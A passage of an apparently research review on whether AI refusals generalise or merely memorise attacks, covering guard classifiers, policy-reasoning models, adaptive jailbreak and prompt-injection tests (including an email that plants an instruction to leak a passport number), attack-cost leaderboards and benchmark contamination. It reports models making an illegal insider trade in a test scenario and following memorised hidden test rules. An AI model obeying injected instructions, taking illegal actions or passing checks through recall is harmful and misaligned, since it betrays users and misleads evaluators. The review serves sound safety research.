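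The choice of harmless prompts is a less obvious problem. Ordinary conversations presumably contain few requests that are in code or wrapped in elaborate instructions, so the guard could have done well by blocking anything that looked encoded or wrapped. Some of the imitations would have encouraged this, since the model that wrote them sometimes kept the wrapping and lost the harmful request. Testing the guard on harmless requests in the same wrappers would have shown whether it was doing this. Peng and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning on WildChat probably made the guard better at handling WildChat prompts in particular. Its low refusal rate on those prompts may not hold for other harmless ones.

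Stopping attacks that closely resemble the training examples is still useful, because real attacks seem to change slowly. But the experiment supports generalization within a family of attacks and provides little evidence about broader generalization, because the team included all six families in training.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic has since tested guard models on attacks that differ more from the training data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Language models generated prompts and answers for each category, then paraphrased and translated them and wrapped them in known attacks. The permitted categories included a lot of ordinary chemistry, so the mention of a chemical was a poor guide to whether a prompt was harmful. The team used this data to train one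 classifier for prompts and another for answers.

The held-out test contained 5,681 attack attempts built with methods the team had not used to vary the training data. Some were entirely new, and some were designed to get past classifiers. The team discarded attacks that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attempts on its own and over 95% with the classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals of real user traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

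The team also found that classifiers generally did better with more training data and more kinds of rewording, consistent with the argument from variety. When screening prompts, larger classifiers had a smaller performance gap between familiar and held-out attacks. This is some of the better evidence that generalization improves with model capability.

The 95% figure needs qualification. Each attempt pursued one of ten requests about chemical weapons, the subject of the written rules, so the attempts tested new exploits but not new areas of harm. The team also set the blocking thresholds using the same dataset the held-out attempts came from. And the answer classifier did better on held-out attacks than on familiar ones, which generalization alone would not produce. Sharma and colleagues explain that the held-out methods were new only to the prompt classifier. The answers were not explicitly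 outside the answer classifier's training distribution, and the held-out attacks garbled them more often, which probably made them look suspicious.

The result is also more informative about guard models than about the refusals of the chat model, which let 86% of the attempts through. In preliminary experiments, the same team found that fine-tuning a chat model on successful attacks "did not reliably generalize well", for example from text to code.

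Later testers found two kinds of attack that got past these classifiers, one that scattered the request through a longer text and one that disguised the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. They also trained probes, small classifiers that read the chat model's internal activity, and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks had never appeared in the training data. The best probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. Separating the attacks by author helps avoid near-copies of one person's work, but two people can easily use the same published method. They also note that their scoring may underestimate the success rate, because it counts an attack as blocked if the classifier flags it at any point, however late.

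People paid to find new attacks are a harder test than a fixed set of attacks. The 2025 design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts, meaning attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the target questions. The newest system had one in about 198,000 attempts, while refusing only 0.05% of real traffic. This is encouraging, but a rate based on one failure is very uncertain. If failures are independent, the old rate would produce an average of 3.7 failures in that many attempts, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the paid program found attacks that worked across the whole domain against an intermediate version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

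### Models that reason from a policy

The rules in Anthropic's method shape the classifier's training data, but the classifier is not given them. OpenAI has tried teaching rules directly to the chat model. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that a model trained only on labeled examples has to "reverse engineer the ideal behavior" and often gets the boundary wrong. A model that has learned the rule and has time to reason can work out whether the rule covers a request, however the user has worded it.

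The training starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. OpenAI puts the relevant policy text in front of each prompt and collects reasoning and answers that refer to it. It then removes the policy text and trains the model on the prompts, reasoning and answers, so that the model has to recall the policy. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a second model, which can read the policy, judges to be good. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that developers don't just supply the policy with every prompt because its length slows the model down and the model may overlook the part that matters.

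In an example that OpenAI published, the o1 model decodes an encoded request, recognizes that the user wants help evading the police, and refuses. A memorized phrase could hardly have triggered this refusal, because the harmful words appeared only after decoding. OpenAI also reports strong generalization to unfamiliar safety scenarios, but it doesn't explain in its announcement what it left out of training. Even a model that has learned the rule may not refuse. OpenAI says it used this method for its o-series models, which include the ones that noted the possible harm in past-tense requests and often answered anyway.

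OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides more recent evidence. It tests the model without the separate classifiers that protect it in use. Other models wrote the attack prompts, and half of those in each fixed test came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. In a second test, attackers adapted over several turns. OpenAI describes these attackers as "quite different from the attackers used for training", and takes Astra's improvement over earlier models as promising evidence of generalization.

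An overall score on a fixed test averages the refusal rates for the familiar and held-out attackers, but it still limits how large the gap between them can be. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of its cybersecurity attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If half of those prompts came from a held-out attacker, Astra must have refused at least 83% of that half, even if it refused every prompt in the other, so the gap could be at most 17 points.

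The comparison with older models is less informative because the attackers in the system card's fixed tests wrote their prompts to get past earlier GPT models. Those models were bound to score badly, and Astra may have scored better simply because the prompts fit it less well. The results also don't show that policy reasoning caused the improvement, since OpenAI trained Astra on attacks as well.

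A guard model that reads its policy at the time of use allows a cleaner test in principle, because an evaluator can write a new policy and check whether the guard applies it. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) tests two such guards. Each had to classify texts under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right for every policy. The larger guard scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking and 32.5% for the model OpenAI built it from. The extra training helped, but the report doesn't mention leaving any policies or attacks out of that training. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still do better than these guards.

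Guards can also respond to superficial features of their policies, such as the order they're listed in, even though that order doesn't affect whether a text violates them. *LPG* (2026) found that reordering the list changed the accuracy of guards that don't reason before answering by up to 7.4 points.

### Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Sonnet 4

*Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, a small case study in the newsletter aithos, makes the most explicit claim of a change between model generations. The researchers took a published scenario from November 2023 in which a model can trade shares on inside information. They wrote 200 variants, half close to the original in length and half much shorter or longer, and ran the original and each variant 100 times on every model. Claude Sonnet 4 never made the illegal trade in about 20,000 runs. Claude Haiku 3 sometimes did, most consistently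 with the published wording and variants of similar length. The researchers conclude that Sonnet 4 applies an abstract rule, while Haiku 3's behavior depends partly on the prompt.

But Haiku 3's results don't fit a memorized refusal. A model that had memorized a refusal of this prompt should do best on the published wording, and Haiku 3 did worse on it than on much shorter or longer versions. According to aithos, Haiku 3's training data predates the prompt's publication, so the model shouldn't have seen it. The original scenario may just be unusually good at tempting models.

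Sonnet 4's perfect record could mean that it learned a general rule, or that it learned this one scenario thoroughly. All 200 variants describe the same situation, and repeating each 100 times doesn't add new ones. A different kind of illegal trade, or a different crime, would have better tested whether the model follows a rule. The study also measures whether a model takes an illegal action, which may not predict how it responds to an attack string. Haiku was the smallest model in its generation while Sonnet was a mid-sized one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of age.

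Two other recent models in the study did much worse, so a later release date did not guarantee consistent refusals. Qwen 3 made the illegal trade in about 31% of runs with the published prompt, and Llama 3.3 did so in more than 85%, though both almost never made it with much shorter versions of the prompt. The researchers suspect that exposure to the published prompt in training made these models more likely to fail on it, but they didn't test this.

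## The view that no fixed test set can settle the question

Researchers from computer security tend to doubt that any set of test prompts, however good, can show how well a model's refusals will hold, which both views so far assume is possible. Their field assumes that attackers know how a defense works and will adjust to it, so they judge a defense by the best attack anyone can find. They use the term "adaptive attack" for an attack adjusted to a particular defense.

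The argument itself is short. Let A be all the attacks that someone could make within a given budget, and S the attacks in a test set. Since S is part of A,

max{ASR(a) : a in S} ≤ max{ASR(a) : a in A}.

The attack success rate on a fixed test set is a lower bound on the worst-case rate, so the test can show that a defense is weak but not that it is strong. Newer attacks may raise the measured rate, but it remains a lower bound. The same is true of holdouts. The developer has never seen the attacks in a temporal holdout, but the people who wrote them may never have seen the defense.

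### Thirteen broken defenses

The best-known evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as images, slightly altered so that a classifier mislabels them. Almost no defense proposed in 2017 came with an adaptive test, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether the better tests had led to better defenses. They picked 13 defenses from leading machine-learning conferences, mostly for image classifiers, and got around all of them. Most added no robustness. Every team behind the defenses agreed that the attacks worked, except one that didn't reply.

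One of the 13, k-Winners Take All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image then cause erratic jumps in the output, so the usual attack, which improves the image in small steps, has no reliable direction to follow. Images that fool the classifier still exist, but that attack no longer finds them. This is a little like a memorized refusal, since both stop a known attack without removing the weakness.

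Many of the original tests were called adaptive but reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense, without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks and only well-known tools, but no single attack would have worked on all 13 defenses. They conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. They say it takes a strong adaptive test to show that a defense works, but they don't say that the ideas behind the defenses are worthless.

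Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion about defenses for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They asked whether a well-resourced attacker could break each defense, rather than how hard that would be.

### Google's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes fixed and adaptive tests that Google DeepMind ran on the same models. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to a stranger.

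Prompt injection is related to the problem of harmful requests, but it calls for a different response. A jailbreak comes from the user, and the model should usually refuse it. In an injection, the user has done nothing wrong, so the model should finish the user's task and ignore the planted instruction. That instruction may also look innocent, such as a request to forward an email, so a model could refuse every request for harmful content and still obey it. These results are therefore better evidence about how to test defenses than about refusals. They do leave much less room for judging errors, because a program can check whether the model sent the private data.

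Google trained Gemini 2.5 on a large set of successful injections. Shi and colleagues first tested it on 1,799 fixed prompts containing attacks optimized against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The prompts involved five tools, such as a calendar, that Google had left out of the adversarial training, so this test was already a kind of holdout. The team then reran three attack methods directly against Gemini 2.5, without the other safeguards in Google's products.

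| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor–critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random-text search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests they would have thought Gemini 2.5 more robust than it is. They are right, but comparing 18% with 94.6% exaggerates the gap, because the 18% is an average over the whole fixed set, while each figure in the table is for the best attack a method found. The average of the table's six figures fell from 89% for Gemini 2.0 to 42% for Gemini 2.5, so the training helped a good deal even against adaptive attacks.

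The training data included the email tool but not the calendar. The results are weak evidence of memorization, because only one of the three attack methods fits that explanation. Tree search did far better on the calendar, as one would expect if the model had learned to be careful only with familiar tools. But the actor–critic attack lost about 38% of its success on each tool, and random-text search nearly stopped working on both.

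The team also tested eight add-on defenses for Gemini 2.0, using adaptive attacks, optimized with the defense in place, and fixed attacks, optimized without it. The adaptive attacks did at least as well in 16 of 24 comparisons, and the fixed attacks did better in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defenses gave the search a poor signal to follow without being robust, as k-Winners Take All did. An adaptive test therefore also gives only a lower bound on vulnerability, and sometimes a weaker one than a fixed test. The team recommends running both.

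### How large the gap is

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, measured the gap between the success rates of fixed and adaptive attacks against seven published defenses against prompt injection. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model does simulated office, banking and travel tasks. For each defense, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful of six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

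Some of this gap may come from the choice of test cases. The team ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, because adaptive attacks take a lot of resources. All 40 were cases in which a simple fixed attack had already worked on the undefended model. Suppose half of the 420 cases were vulnerable in this way, and all the fixed attacks' successes fell in that half. The fixed attacks would then have scored about 43% on vulnerable cases without any adaptation. Running them on the same 40 cases would have shown how much of the gap came from the choice of cases.

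Against the undefended Qwen3-4B, a group of fixed attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time on average, and one adaptive attack succeeded 57.5% of the time on the 40 cases. This 24-point gap exists with no defense to get around, so the adaptive figures partly reflect easier cases or a stronger search. Adaptive attacks would probably do better in an equal comparison too, but we can't tell from these numbers by how much.

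### Cost to break as a measure

If a good enough attacker can break every defense, evaluators can still compare defenses by how much effort it takes to break them. Shi and colleagues needed less than $10 to build a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures effort by the time it takes to attack a model, and calls this a rough measure.

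FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) has since put the cost in dollars. The team collected 67 building blocks for attacks, such as role-play framings, encodings and appeals to authority, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. An attack counted as universal, meaning reusable, if it got harmful help on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

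| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 expert ones | Cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The two lower costs are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on random search by the number of universal attacks it found. This average can't be calculated when the search finds none, so the other two costs are statistical bounds. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333. The bound depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried and can't be used to rank Fable 5 against Sol.

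The exact dollar figures deserve little weight. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for Grok 4.5's weakest area, cyberattacks, at $24. The technical report also has a more elaborate estimate, roughly

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works.

On this estimate, finding a universal attack on Grok costs $206 for cyberattack requests, the most of the four areas in which any random attack was universal. The ranking of the models is much more stable than the cost estimates and held under every change of assumptions that Timm and colleagues tried. In a check against human labels, the automated judge missed 23.6% of real successes. At that rate, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%, so the true number of universal attacks is probably higher than the number counted.

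A more basic limitation is that none of these attacks was adaptive, meaning revised in response to the target. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They measured the cost of searching a fixed pool, and an attacker who learns from each failure might spend much less. The announcement accordingly calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

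Timm and colleagues mostly wrote new versions of published attack techniques because they expected developers to have patched the exact public prompts. This assumes that some refusals depend on wording. They could have tested that assumption directly by running the original prompts alongside the new versions.

Random and expert attacks also found much the same weak points. Across ten combinations of model (Grok or Gemini) and area, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search may therefore be enough to find where a model is weak, at least for attacks made from these building blocks.

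### What adaptive attacks don't explain

Adaptive tests measure how strong a defense is, but not why it fails. In the toy example described earlier, new role-play strings get past the string list 60% of the time and the request rule 2% of the time. An attacker who can keep trying will probably get past both, so an adaptive test that allows many attempts could produce attack success rates near 100% for both.

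The number of attempts needed to break each defense is a better measure here, at about 50 for the rule and fewer than two for the list. But suppose the list grows until it catches 29 of every 30 strings that attackers are likely to try. The remaining string still works 60% of the time, so the overall success rate is now 2%, and breaking the list also takes about 50 attempts. The two defenses then score the same, even though only the list relies on memorized strings. Rewording the listed strings would reveal this difference, because attacks on the list would again succeed 60% of the time and attacks on the rule 2%.

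He, Wang and colleagues used a holdout in this way. After they trained Qwen3-4B on attacks from an automated adaptive attacker, similar attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate for one attack family left out of training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The training attacks were concentrated on two templates. A new adaptive attack also succeeded against the retrained model 40% of the time, but the cause could not have been identified from that figure alone.

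Holdouts also take less effort to run and are easier to repeat. Tree search needed 2,160 queries to find its best attack on each Gemini 2.5 tool, and an adaptive result depends on the attacker's skill and patience as well as on the model. With a fixed set, an evaluator can give every model the same test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports, for each of 54 models, the chance that an attack seeking help with chemical weapons works within one attempt. That chance was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026. The company keeps the test items private, which reduces the risk of memorization but doesn't make the test adaptive. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public tests and a new test of common attack techniques in a new index.

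| Kind of test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of published attacks | That known attacks work | That a defense is strong, or that it does more than recognize known attacks |
| Holdout | Whether a defense carries over to a particular kind of new material | How it will do against someone who adjusts to it |
| Adaptive attack | That a determined attacker can break a defense | Why it broke, or that it is safe if the attack fails |
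| Cost to break | Which defense takes more effort for one kind of attacker | What another attacker would pay, or why a defense is cheap to break |

A holdout test and an adaptive test can give different results without either being wrong. Gemini 2.5 did fairly well on unfamiliar tools but still failed against tree search, as a fairly general defense with some remaining weaknesses would. A defense that fails on reworded attacks should hardly ever withstand adaptive ones, because rewording is one of the first things an adaptive attacker would try.

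## What code benchmarks show about dated and altered problems

Researchers who test programming ability have dealt with memorized test items for longer than safety researchers have. They also use temporal and paraphrase holdouts, and they have a big advantage because they can run a model's program to see whether it works. Their main worry is contamination, the presence of test items or close variants in training data. A model that has seen a problem and its solution can score well just by recalling the solution.

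### Contest dates and training cutoffs

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 problems from programming contests held on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces between May 2023 and May 2024, and labeled each with its contest date. A model wrote ten programs for each problem, and its score was the share that passed every test (about 17 per problem). The dates let an evaluator compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff, or its release date if the developer hasn't published a cutoff.

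The largest drop was in DeepSeek's coding models, released in September 2023. The 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. Jain and colleagues give November 2023 as GPT-4o's cutoff, and its score fell on LeetCode problems from that month onward. Mistral's coding model Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

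GPT-4 Turbo's results make it unlikely that the later problems were simply harder. Its training data ended in April 2023, before any of the contests, so contamination can't have affected its scores, which showed no drastic change from month to month. The drops appeared mainly on LeetCode problems, while scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable for all models, except perhaps in May and June. This suggests that the DeepSeek models had trained on the LeetCode problems but not the AtCoder ones. The Claude 3 models, whose training data ended in August 2023, showed no clear drop on either site.

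Monthly scores are noisy because 235 LeetCode problems over 13 months is only about 18 a month, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of about 12 points. DeepSeek's fall from 60% to almost zero is far too large to be chance, but Codestral's fall of 8 points is less convincing, even though it is measured over longer periods.

Jain and colleagues also compared their LiveCodeBench benchmark with HumanEval+, which adds more tests to HumanEval, an older set of short Python problems. DeepSeek's smallest instruction-tuned model solved 59.8% of HumanEval+ but only 26.3% of the easy LiveCodeBench problems. The models with this kind of gap were mostly fine-tuned open models, while base models and closed models did about equally well on both sets. HumanEval's lower difficulty alone wouldn't produce a gap in only one group of models.

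These models and the benchmark are now old. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes how the company tests models, lists LiveCodeBench as a legacy evaluation, and the company's main index uses newer coding tests. LiveCodeBench is still the best-known example of using dates to look for contamination.

### Questions that lose the drop

The absence of a drop in scores doesn't rule out contamination, as Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) show in *Test of Time*. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025 and used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from 1,098 of them into 1,643 multi-step reasoning questions. They tested eight models on these questions, two with different cutoffs from each of four developers.

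Scores averaged 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from after the cutoff than on questions from before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 3.78. One might expect the opposite, because papers like these are common in training data. Zhang and colleagues can't explain the rise, but they suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results, which make for easier questions. If so, that trend could have hidden a small drop in scores after the cutoff.

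The team then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 papers in the collection, keeping the original wording. They also had o4-mini reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same programs would still solve them, and reword questions about dated events from Wikipedia. The table gives the change in score after the cutoff, in percentage points.

| Source | Original wording | Written or reworded by a model |
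|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and physics papers | −0.7 to −2.3 (three models) | +2.19 (average of eight models) |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Clear drop | No clear drop |
| Wikipedia events, GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.65 | −0.62 |
| Wikipedia events, GPT-4 | −1.04 | +2.81 |
| Wikipedia events, GPT-4o mini | −7.59 | −4.99 |

The drops on the 400 papers are weak evidence by themselves. With 2,000 blanks, five per paper, chance would often produce a two-point gap. Fill-in-the-blank questions from an earlier benchmark's papers showed larger drops, of 3.5 to 5.3 points, on three other models. The LiveCodeBench result is more striking because the statements were reworded while the problems and solutions stayed the same. It fits the idea that the models had recognized the old statements, although rewording could also have removed the drop by making the newer problems easier to follow.

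About two thirds of GPT-4o mini's drop on the Wikipedia questions remained after rewording. This makes sense because a model can solve a reworded programming problem by reasoning, but it can't work out an event that is missing from its training data. A drop after the cutoff can therefore reflect missing knowledge as well as memorized questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models connect a question with its source. They used OLMo 2, a model with public training data, and 40 papers that they knew were in that data. They applied influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer, to a sample of 10,000 documents. The source paper ranked first for 31 of the 40 fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 7 of the 40 questions that a model had written. All the papers were in the training data, so the difference must come from the questions.

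The drop after a cutoff thus depends heavily on whether the model can recognize the wording. A model may gain little from a document it trained on when a question uses different words. An evaluator who sees no drop can't tell whether the model never saw the material or saw it in a form that didn't help. Forecasting researchers have proved that before-and-after scores cannot identify leakage.

### Changing the task itself

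Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that rewording a benchmark tends to make it less useful and less difficult. An alternative is to write new problems that match the old ones in style and difficulty. The paper cites a 2024 test in which researchers wrote a private mirror of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy on the new problems was up to 13% lower for some model families, including Mistral's. A mirror tests the same skill without the familiar wording, but the comparison is fair only if the new problems are as easy as the old ones.

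Researchers can also change a problem's requirements so that a memorized solution becomes wrong. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released in October 2026, does this with 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. It makes small changes to the requirements or starting code, such as asking for lowercase filenames, and updates the tests to match.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ran two recent models on both versions of the 89 tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. Qin and colleagues think the models may be overfitted to the original tasks. That is plausible, but a changed requirement may also be easier to overlook or harder to meet. Testing a model that had never seen the originals would help settle this, because its score should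 stay about the same if the two versions are equally hard. Both models still solved more than 60% of the altered tasks, so most of their success didn't depend on the exact originals.

What Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote while working gives more specific evidence of memorization. Some coding benchmarks grade programs with hidden tests, which can enforce rules that the task description doesn't mention. According to Qin and colleagues, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found that in 23.3% of its attempts at tasks from one of these benchmarks, Terminal-Bench, the model stated such rules as if they were in its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, Kimi K3.1 Pro still followed the original rule.

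Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment and found apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks with Kimi K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 with Kimi K3. When they asked the models to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 and 6 out of 66. An automatic judge made these counts, and some of the rules may have been guessable. In one task, the model had to harmonize a melody in the style of Bach, and it listed the exact range allowed for each of the four voices. Vocal ranges are fairly conventional, so a model might guess some of them, but it is much less likely to guess all four. It is stronger evidence when a model keeps following a rule that the task now contradicts, because a model that was guessing what a sensible task would require wouldn't choose that rule.

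### Giving no credit for leaked items

Qin and colleagues also found that some base models, which have not yet had instruction training, can write out whole test sets. They gave each of four models a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it answered. Some models then produced other questions and answers from the same test, none of which were in the prompt.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's problems together with their reference solutions. It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, and 80.1% of GSM8K. In one HumanEval problem, it repeated the original's misspelling of "example" as "examble", which is hard to explain unless the model had trained on the text.

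The researchers count an item as leaked only if the model reproduces the complete question, any answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. They ignore differences in capital letters and spacing but don't accept paraphrases. They then compute what they call an Anti-Hack score, which marks every leaked item wrong:

Anti-Hack score = (1/n) · Σᵢ cᵢ(1 − ℓᵢ).

Here n is the number of test items, cᵢ is 1 if the model answered item i correctly in an ordinary test, and ℓᵢ is 1 if item i leaked. The averages below cover 20 benchmarks.

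| Base model | Share of HumanEval reproduced | Average score | Average Anti-Hack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last after the adjustment for leaked items. On HumanEval, its score falls from 100 to 3.66, the highest adjusted score possible with 96.3% of the items leaked. A model with the same share of leaked items would get 3.66 even if it could have solved every problem without seeing it first. The adjusted score is therefore better understood as a penalty for leakage than as an estimate of ability.

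The published figures allow a comparison of accuracy on leaked and other items, which shows more directly how much recall helped. On GSM8K, ERNIE scored 91.21 before the adjustment and 17.21 after it, so it answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly and about 86% of the rest. On OpenBookQA, it answered about 99% of the leaked questions correctly and about 97% of the rest. Either recall added little, or the model had also seen most of the items it didn't reproduce. The second explanation can't be ruled out, since Qin and colleagues say that finding no leaked items doesn't prove the training data were clean.

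The strict matching rule can miss leaks. ERNIE reproduced only 6.1% of HumanEval+, presumably because the reference solutions differ from those in HumanEval, which has the same problems. The rule can also count items that didn't leak. All four models matched 12.6–14.4% of WinoGrande because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, and a model that sees one can easily write the other. The researchers report those matches but don't treat them as evidence of leakage.

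### Training on the same problem in other words

A paraphrase test assumes that a model that has memorized an item will do worse when the wording changes. This assumption fails if the model has already trained on several wordings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the text. For example, two programming exercises may both ask the solver to flatten a nested list into a simple one, but with different descriptions and code.

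They searched the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates of problems in two code benchmarks. The search covered all of the later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the much larger pretraining data. For each test problem, they selected the training texts with the closest embeddings and used a language model to judge which were duplicates. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of problems from Codeforces. The standard filters that developers use to remove test items from training data mostly look for matching text, and so no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

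The Codeforces figure could be too high because of judging errors. A judge that checks 100 candidates per problem and wrongly flags 1.4% of them would report a duplicate for about 76% of problems even if none existed. The researchers therefore had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs. For 28.4% of the Codeforces problems, the closest match was a duplicate, which occasional errors can't explain. The MBPP result is more reliable because about 40% of its close matches were duplicates.

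To test whether such duplicates raise scores, the team then trained Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, and tested it on the original wording of both halves. The table gives the gains in percentage points for MBPP and for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories.

| Training material | Gain on the half used in training | Gain on the other half |
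|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 21.9 | 21.3 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 19.7 to 21.5 | 20.0 to 21.9 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 16.6 | 2.4 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 8.7 | 7.2 |

With exact copies of MBPP items, the model scored 14 points higher on the half it had seen, so an evaluator could have detected the contamination by comparing the halves. With semantic duplicates, both halves gained, and the difference between them was only 1.5 points. On MuSR, even exact copies produced almost no difference between the halves. The smaller MBPP gains are uncertain because each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

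Training on texts that were merely similar to the test items barely changed scores on either benchmark. The gain on the unused half may come partly from learning how such problems usually work, which is a narrow kind of generalization. The MuSR gains didn't carry over to a different set of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those puzzles, so a small improvement might not have shown. Training on the MBPP duplicates did raise HumanEval scores, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

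A more realistic experiment included four duplicates of each MuSR item in the training half among 10,000 training examples, the rate that Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from the MBPP search. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other half than they did when trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, about 6 of the 11 points came from a drop in the clean-data model's score. But on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered scores by more than 8 points.

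A model can therefore pass a paraphrase test on an item that it has effectively trained on. A large drop after rewording is still a warning sign, but without one, the model may have a general skill, or its training data may have included the same problem in enough different forms. For refusals, the second possibility is likely whenever a developer trains on many rewordings of each known attack. Another rewording would then test the model on roughly what it was trained on.

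### Why refusals leave less evidence

Evaluators can check a code answer by running it against tests. The tests may be incomplete, and HumanEval+ lowered some scores by up to 8% by adding more. But running a program takes much less judgment than deciding whether an answer is harmful help. A code answer can also contain evidence that it came from one particular test item, such as a repeated spelling mistake or an unstated filename rule.

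A single refusal is weak evidence that a model has memorized a prompt, because the correct response to every harmful prompt is much the same. Suppose that a model refuses 95% of the harmful prompts it has never seen and 100% of those it has memorized. A refusal then raises the odds that it has memorized the prompt by a factor of only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. By contrast, a model that has never seen a particular 20-line program has practically no chance of reproducing it word for word, so a single match is close to proof of memorization. A long run of refusals is stronger evidence, but only if the evaluator knows how often the model refuses unseen prompts, which requires testing it on prompts held out of training.

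For the same reason, the Anti-Hack score has no direct equivalent. An evaluator could let a base model continue a published list of harmful requests and count the ones it reproduces. This would show that the list was in the pretraining data, but not whether the model later learned to refuse those requests by their wording. Developers usually add refusals after pretraining, and a model can refuse a request it can also recite.

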